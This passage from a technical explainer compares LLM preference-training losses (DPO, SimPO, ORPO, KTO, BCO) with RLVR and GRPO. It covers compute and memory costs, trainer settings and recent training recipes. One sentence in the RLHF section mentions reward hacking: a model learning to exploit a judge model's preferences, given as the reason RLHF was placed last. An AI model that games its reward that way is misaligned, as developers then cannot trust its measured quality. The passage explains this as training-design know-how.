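Someone who left beta at 0.1 would weight almost all pairs equally, as in Li's SimPO runs, and could blame length normalization for poor results caused by the setting. In Meng and colleagues' own tests on DPO, one Mistral model improved and the other got worse.

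DPO's derivation also doesn't cover the length-normalized version. Dividing each answer's share of the KL penalty by its length would nearly justify the loss, by the same calculation that nearly justifies SimPO without a margin. But the method would then optimize a different objective from the one in DPO's proof, so developers who use this version keep DPO's practical form without its exact guarantee.

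TRL also supports a combination of CPO and SimPO, which adds an imitation (SFT) term to SimPO. Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer* documentation recommends the combination for more stable training and better performance. But Meng and colleagues found that adding an SFT term to SimPO lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, though it preserved more of the model's arithmetic ability.

### How much does dropping the reference model save?

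Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less time to run and used about 10% less memory than a plain implementation of DPO, which also has to run the reference model.

Both figures are close to a rough estimate. The backward pass, which computes how to change the weights, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, which computes probabilities. Training on an answer therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes. DPO adds a fourth forward pass, through the reference model, so removing that pass should save about a quarter of the computation.

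Full training with the Adam optimizer typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A frozen reference copy of the weights adds 2 bytes per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training takes 128 gigabytes and the reference takes 16, or 11% of the total. Activations, the intermediate results of each pass, take additional memory that depends on the length of the answers.

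But DPO users can avoid much of this overhead without changing the loss. Because the reference model is frozen and the dataset is fixed, its log-probabilities never change, so a user can compute them once, store them, and remove the reference model before training starts. Over three passes through the data, DPO then takes 10 units of compute for each answer instead of 12, while SimPO takes 9.

Lambert recommends this and says it reduces peak memory by about 50%. That is far more than Meng and colleagues saved with SimPO, which removes the reference model altogether. A 50% reduction would require the two sets of weights to take up nearly all the memory, so the saving for full training is probably closer to Meng and colleagues' figure.

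TRL can't store reference scores for datasets that arrive as a stream, or when the user updates the reference model during training. Storing them also doesn't help if the model generates new answers as it trains, because each new answer needs a new reference score.

Training with LoRA makes the advantage SimPO and ORPO get from not using a reference model even smaller. Switching off LoRA's added weights gives back the reference model, so methods that use one don't need a second copy of the model.

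ORPO also removes the separate SFT stage, but the way developers now use SFT makes this less attractive. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon use SFT to build most of the model's abilities. They trained on 9 million examples for three passes, using 512 GPUs. To merge preference training into a stage like that, a developer would have to either obtain a rejected answer for each of millions of examples or apply ORPO's odds term to only a small part of the data. A short separate stage on a smaller set of pairs is easier to arrange, and ORPO also scored better as a separate stage in the tuned comparison.

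Someone with time for only a few runs has a reason to prefer DPO to SimPO, even if both methods would reach the same score after a long search. SimPO adds a margin to the search and has no reference policy to limit the damage from a learning rate that is too high. This argument for DPO is weaker than its popularity might suggest, because DPO's best beta varied widely across the tasks in that comparison, so its users can't rely on one value either.

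### KTO and unpaired feedback

A company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks usually has only one answer to each prompt. KTO can use this data directly, while DPO would need a second answer and a ranking.

According to Hugging Face's current *KTO Trainer* documentation, some users have trained successfully on only good answers or only bad ones, though Hugging Face advises a low learning rate if all the answers are bad. The trainer also accepts ordinary preference pairs and splits them into separate examples.

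Small batches give a poor estimate of KTO's reference point, so Hugging Face recommends processing at least four examples at a time, and between 16 and 128 for each update. The learning rate should usually be no higher than 0.000001 when beta is 0.1, and lower still if beta is lower.

KTO's batch-size problem comes from its estimated reference point. Users can turn that estimate off by choosing the trainer's unpaired version of APO-Zero, which works with any batch size. Hugging Face suggests this version when the good answers in the data are better than the model's usual output.

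Loss aversion is also off by default in the KTO trainer, even though Hugging Face describes KTO as weighting good and bad answers differently "to reflect human loss aversion". Users can therefore run the trainer without loss aversion or the estimated reference point and still train on unpaired labels, which is what most people want from KTO.

BCO supports the same conclusion. Like KTO, it learns from unpaired labels, but it treats the task as ordinary classification and doesn't depend on prospect theory. Yet Hugging Face returned KTO to its stable list, while BCO's separate trainer is still experimental. KTO started earlier and has more users, which could explain this just as well as any difference in quality.

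### The move to checkable rewards

The biggest change in practice since 2024 has been the growing use of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for tasks such as mathematics and programming, rather than a switch from one preference loss to another. In RLVR, the model attempts a problem, a program checks whether the answer is correct, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

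The best-known algorithm for this is GRPO, which compares each attempt with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts at a problem are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a score of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any rescaling. Giving every attempt an extra point would not change these scores. GRPO therefore cancels anything that affects all the answers to a prompt equally, as the subtraction in DPO does.

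A checker can also provide data for DPO, by pairing a correct attempt with a wrong one, as Li did with arithmetic problems. But the pairs become outdated as the model improves, whereas reinforcement learning keeps collecting new attempts. Avoiding this collection was one of DPO's main attractions, but better software has since made collecting attempts easier. Of the nine libraries in Hugging Face's comparison, five supported DPO, and all but Tinker, which provides only basic building blocks, supported some form of reinforcement learning.

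Lambert hypothesizes that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that it has a low profile among leading developers because most large labs have the engineers to run methods with a higher peak performance. Public evidence on the size of the gap is limited. In experiments with Llama 2 13B that Interconnects describes, replacing DPO with PPO on the same data raised the average score by 1.2 points. Lambert had also heard in private conversations that PPO's advantage could be well above 5%, but didn't know which tests those claims were based on.

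In the same experiments, performance depended on the dataset as well as the algorithm. DPO improved on the starting model by 1.3 points with an older, noisier dataset and by 2.9 points with UltraFeedback.

Preferences still matter for tasks that no program can check. Chang and colleagues' recipe has eight stages, starting with SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. The last stage is RLHF, in which a judge model rewards answers to open-ended requests. The overview lists no separate DPO stage.

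The recipe relied mostly on checkable rewards and put RLHF last, because a judge's preferences are easier to exploit than a mathematical checker and a late stage gives the model less time to learn to exploit them. RLHF clearly improved the answers it targeted, raising the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing questions and from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts. The official version of the model that training started from still did better on creative writing, at 60.3%.

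Other recent recipes use preference losses before or instead of reinforcement learning because they take less compute. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with length-normalized DPO and then with RLVR. Lambert thinks DPO suits recipes like OLMo 3's, where the SFT data come from many teacher models and leave the model with an uneven distribution over answers. He expects it to help less when the earlier training is cleaner.

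### Adoption with and without the theory

DPO's derivation contributed to its adoption mostly by producing a loss that takes little compute and that anyone who can run SFT can use. A loss with the same advantages but no proof might have spread just as quickly. There is little sign that practitioners chose DPO because its minimum matches the RLHF optimum, since they readily change it in ways that break the match, such as averaging log-probabilities over tokens or adding other losses.

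KTO's derivation helped lead Ethayarajh and colleagues to the feature that people use, a loss that scores each answer separately. But the feature doesn't depend on their theory, since BCO has it too without that theory. SimPO's length normalization is even less connected to a derivation, since Meng and colleagues argued for it on practical grounds.

OLMo 3 is a good test of whether theory guides the choice of loss. Its developers built preference pairs with delta learning, which is based on the idea that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. In Lambert's example, the chosen answer comes from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion. If the larger model's answer is always the chosen one, nobody has to compare the two, and the labels don't measure how often people would prefer one answer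 to the other.

The Bradley–Terry model then has no human choices to describe. The labels are also unanimous by construction, and Azar and colleagues showed that with unanimous labels DPO's loss has no finite minimum, while IPO's does. By that argument, IPO should have been the natural choice for such data, but OLMo 3's developers used DPO.
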